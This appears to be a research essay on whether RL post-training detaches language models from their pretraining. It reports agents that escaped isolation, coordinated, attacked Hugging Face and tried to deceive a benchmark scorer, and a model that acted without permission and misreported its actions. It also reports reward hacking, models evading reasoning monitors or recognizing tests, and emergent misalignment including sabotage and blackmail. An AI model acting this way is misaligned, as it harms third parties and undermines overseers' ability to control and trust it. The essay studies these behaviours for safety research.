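A reader of the project reports that requiring too much text can also turn a model's reasoning into nonsense. The reader trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its reasoning grew shorter because the task was too hard. Adding a penalty for reasoning outside 800 to 1,200 tokens then produced strange, rambling English, and a target of around 1,600 tokens produced complete gibberish. With a looser range of 200 to 1,000 tokens, the reasoning stayed normal. The nonsense seems to have been padding. This is an anecdote, and the reader had deleted the logs.

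*Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives* describes another small experiment, with Qwen models, which its author considers evidence against the compression explanation. Repetition is also hard to explain as compression. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* asks why an efficient language would repeat a word several times in a row, and compares o3's wording to language drift.

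All of these experiments used models much smaller than o3, and a larger model might find a workable shorthand where a small one can only guess. Newer models do use less text. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional work with 22% fewer output tokens. That reduction could come from a length penalty or from the model trying fewer approaches that fail.

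### Is it still human language?

People often reply to the o3 examples that they are plainly derived from human text. o3 writes English words and uses some of them in roughly their usual sense, whereas a system that had left human language behind might write random-looking symbols. This is good evidence that o3's vocabulary came from human text, but weaker evidence that human usage still determines what the words mean, because a model can give an English word a private meaning, as Lee and colleagues' translation agents did with "punk".

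Researchers could find out what odd passages in a model's reasoning do by editing them partway through and letting the model continue. The results would distinguish between several of the proposed causes.

| Effect on accuracy | Likely role of the odd text |
|---|---|
| Deleting it makes no difference | None |
| Deleting it hurts, but filler of the same length works as well | More computation, or a break from earlier reasoning |
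| Filler hurts, but a plain English version works as well | Ordinary meaning in unusual words |
| Only the original wording works | A private meaning, or dependence on particular tokens |

Even the last result wouldn't prove that pretraining had stopped mattering, since the private meaning might have developed from the ordinary one. To check this, researchers could apply the same RL to models pretrained on different data and see whether the odd words differed.

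KL divergence would also be an unreliable measure of how much a model's reasoning has changed. The SPAR researchers also rewarded their models for moving away from the reference model, and many of the resulting models solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of meaningless tokens. Their divergence from the starting model was presumably large, but their reasoning had hardly changed.

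Readability scores are hard to compare across studies. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some researchers define legibility by whether a person can follow the text, and others by whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. Text can also read smoothly while skipping a step that only a strong model could fill in. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cautions that readable reasoning may not represent the process that produced the answer. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

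### Working on the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents put great effort into satisfying an automatic scorer. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a code called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

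Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included that check, so submitting the flag would probably have worked. The agents instead spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the scoring process. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

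This looks consistent with RL having taught a model to care about scores above everything else. One of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

But the incident also has many features that human text could explain. People cheat on tests, break into computers and organize themselves on message boards, and they write about all of it. The agents chose names for themselves, assigned one another work and agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO. When one found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. If OpenAI trained each agent only on its own score, this is easier to explain by human examples of teamwork than by reward.

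*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, describes an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents launched, but many of the others never found the board, so that percentage is weak evidence of how an agent with an impossible task usually behaves.

METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific RL runs reinforced this kind of misbehavior. Without that information, we can't infer from the incident how much RL it takes to produce such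 misbehavior.

Researchers could distinguish reward-seeking from an imitation of human cheating by offering rewards that no person would want. They could give an agent a useful task, let it discover that the scorer counts something pointless, such as blank lines, and have the user say that the score will be thrown away. A human-like helper, or even a human-like cheat, would have little reason to add blank lines. If later checkpoints in an RL run added more of them than earlier ones did, reward-seeking would be a better explanation than imitation.

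### Astra's successors

OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model acted without permission and did not report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. RL that rewards finished tasks would tend to favor persistence, so OpenAI's choice of rewards could have caused the problem.

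According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and address the deceptive behavior with RL that rewards correct behavior. If models with the same base behave very differently after different RL, post-training must have a strong influence. That would not show that the base model no longer influences behavior. Testing that would require applying the same RL to different base models.

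Rates of reward hacking, which means exploiting a gap in the scoring to get credit without doing the task, varied widely between models in one independent test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays the results from the startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All of these models have presumably gone through a great deal of RL, so differences this large probably depend more on what each developer rewarded than on how much RL it used.

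Users' experience of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't fully match its low score. thezvi collects mostly negative reactions and thinks the model is very good at finding what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. In evaluations that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found the model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and saw more signs that it recognizes when it is being tested. A model can avoid obvious cheating and still write its reports to please a grader, and one that recognizes tests may behave better in them than elsewhere.

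### When cheating changes character

RL can also appear to change a model's whole character. Anthropic reported the best-known case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic used RL to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests and gave them information about the exploits. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many others.

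Anthropic then repeated the training with a system prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the wider misbehavior. This method, called inoculation prompting, worked more reliably than the other remedies Anthropic tried.

Jose and Stastny, working with the safety group Redwood Research, reproduced both results with the public model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway, such as ending the program before the tests could run. Training lasted just 24 steps of GRPO, with five runs for each condition.

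They then measured misalignment in three ways. An automated auditor held conversations designed to bring out bad behavior, one scenario gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, and another let it frame a colleague for breaking the rules. An overall score averaged ten measures from these tests.

By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time, and their misalignment scores had risen along with their cheating. Scores did not rise this way in models that never learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of the models that never learned to.

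These results are hard to explain without the pretrained prior. Nothing in the reward favored framing a colleague, and an agent trained from scratch that learned to cheat on programming tests would have no basis for connecting the two. The connection is easy to find in human writing, because someone who cheats in one setting is more likely to be dishonest in others.

A rival explanation is that RL created a general drive for reward, and that blackmail was another way to get it. If so, the inoculated models should have behaved just as badly, since they earned reward by the same cheating. They behaved better, which counts against this explanation.

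### How a prompt changes the lesson

Marks and colleagues explain inoculation by asking what a response implies about the character who gives it. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting instead of bullying. One can write the idea as a form of Bayes' rule. If M is a malicious character, H is a helpful one, and y is the model's response to prompt x, then

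$$\frac{P(M \mid x, y)}{P(H \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, M)}{P(y \mid x, H)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(H)}$$

Suppose the malicious character starts with a probability of 0.1%. Without permission to cheat, a malicious programmer cheats half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. One instance of cheating then raises the probability of the malicious character to about 5%, and a second raises it to 71%. If the prompt permits cheating and both characters would do it half the time, the probability stays at 0.1% however often the model cheats. Real training is less tidy than this example, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of the Bayesian view is too strong.

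The amount of RL cannot predict the difference between Jose and Stastny's ordinary and inoculated runs, which had the same starting model, problems and number of steps. Their compute shares were therefore about equal, and their rewards could convey at most the same amount of information. The match isn't perfect, because an inoculation prompt can make cheating start sooner. KL divergence might differ between the runs, but you couldn't tell from it which run had produced a malicious character. R1-Zero was trained for more than 400 times as many steps, and DeepSeek's account of it describes mixed languages and longer reasoning rather than malice.

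### Changing the meaning beforehand

If meanings from earlier training steer RL, changing those meanings beforehand should change the outcome. Jose and Stastny tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when RL taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

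Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behavior. Alternatively, the model may have spent more of its training cheating because it learned to cheat sooner. The documents had also raised misalignment somewhat before RL, mainly in the blackmail scenario. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

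In a further experiment, they trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions. After RL taught the model to cheat, it adopted those positions. New associations could evidently steer what the model learned from RL, while an association from earlier training was much harder to replace. This is a form of the counterfactual test, and the starting model still influenced the outcome of these short runs. The experiment doesn't show whether that influence would last through thousands of steps.

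### Protection that depends on context

Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested. Even where inoculation does work, the misalignment may be hidden rather than absent.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for hidden misalignment after supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

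Training on insecure computer code had similar effects. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Later training on 10,000 helpful examples did not remove the effect.

Models trained with an inoculation prompt could also become misaligned when a similar prompt appeared later, even one with the opposite meaning. This complicates the explanation based on character, because the model may partly have learned to confine bad behavior to prompts of a certain form, regardless of their meaning. Training on the model's own answers, as RL does, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL itself.

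Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by running the same RL with a prompt of the same form that forbids cheating. If the prompt's meaning matters, the misalignment should get worse, because the model would also be disobeying instructions when it cheats. If the model merely ties its behavior to the prompt's form, the prohibition should protect against misalignment about as well as permission does.

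### How much does a persona explain?

These experiments fit the persona selection model fairly well, but they also complicate it. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature controlling emergent misalignment. Researchers could strengthen or suppress the misbehavior by adjusting this feature, which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The bad character therefore seems to have existed before fine-tuning brought it out. Marks and colleagues also cite comparisons in which only a small share of a model's internal features, under 1% in one case, were specific to the post-trained version. They warn that researchers may find inherited features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

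Dubiński and colleagues argue that models learn "conditional personas" as well as a general one, so a seemingly trivial cue can bring out a completely different character. If so, a description of the usual assistant would predict behavior only in the usual settings. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the persona model to common safety methods and notes that its assessment of each method depends on how much of a model's behavior the persona explains, which the persona model does not specify.

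Marks and colleagues themselves treat this as unsettled. They describe one extreme in which the network has goals of its own and only plays the assistant, and another in which it is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. In an intermediate possibility, post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters.

They illustrate it with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no character lies, but the model as a whole still deceives the user. RL could similarly train a model to switch to whichever character earns the most reward. Each reply would seem human, but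 the reward would determine when the model switches.

They expect much more post-training would give RL more opportunities to create goals that don't belong to any character, especially in settings with no human precedent, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data. But later models also learn from text about earlier AI assistants, which could give them a ready-made character to build on.

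### When the signs mislead

Each sign can appear in a model that pretraining still anchors and be missing from one that it no longer does.

| Sign | Present although the prior still anchors | Absent although the prior no longer anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Strange reasoning text | RL brings out habits or odd words that the starting model already favored | The developer rewards readable text |
| Effort aimed at the grader | The model imitates people who cheat | Training penalizes cheating, or the model recognizes tests |
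| A changed character | A little RL brings out another character from human text | The developer rewards a friendly manner, or RL chooses among human-like characters |

A change in reasoning can also bring a model closer to its pretraining. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) finds that RL with verifiable rewards switches a model's reasoning from the language of the question to the language that dominated its pretraining. A model asked a question in Korean might switch to reasoning in English because it learned English best, though a user could mistake this for a move away from its training data.

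As with R1 and Composer, rewarding readable text, honest reports or a pleasant manner makes these traits less informative about whether pretraining still anchors the model's behavior. Developers have good reasons to use such rewards, but they could preserve the evidence by keeping a copy of the model from before those rewards began, or by leaving a few harmless habits untouched by any reward and tracking them throughout the run.
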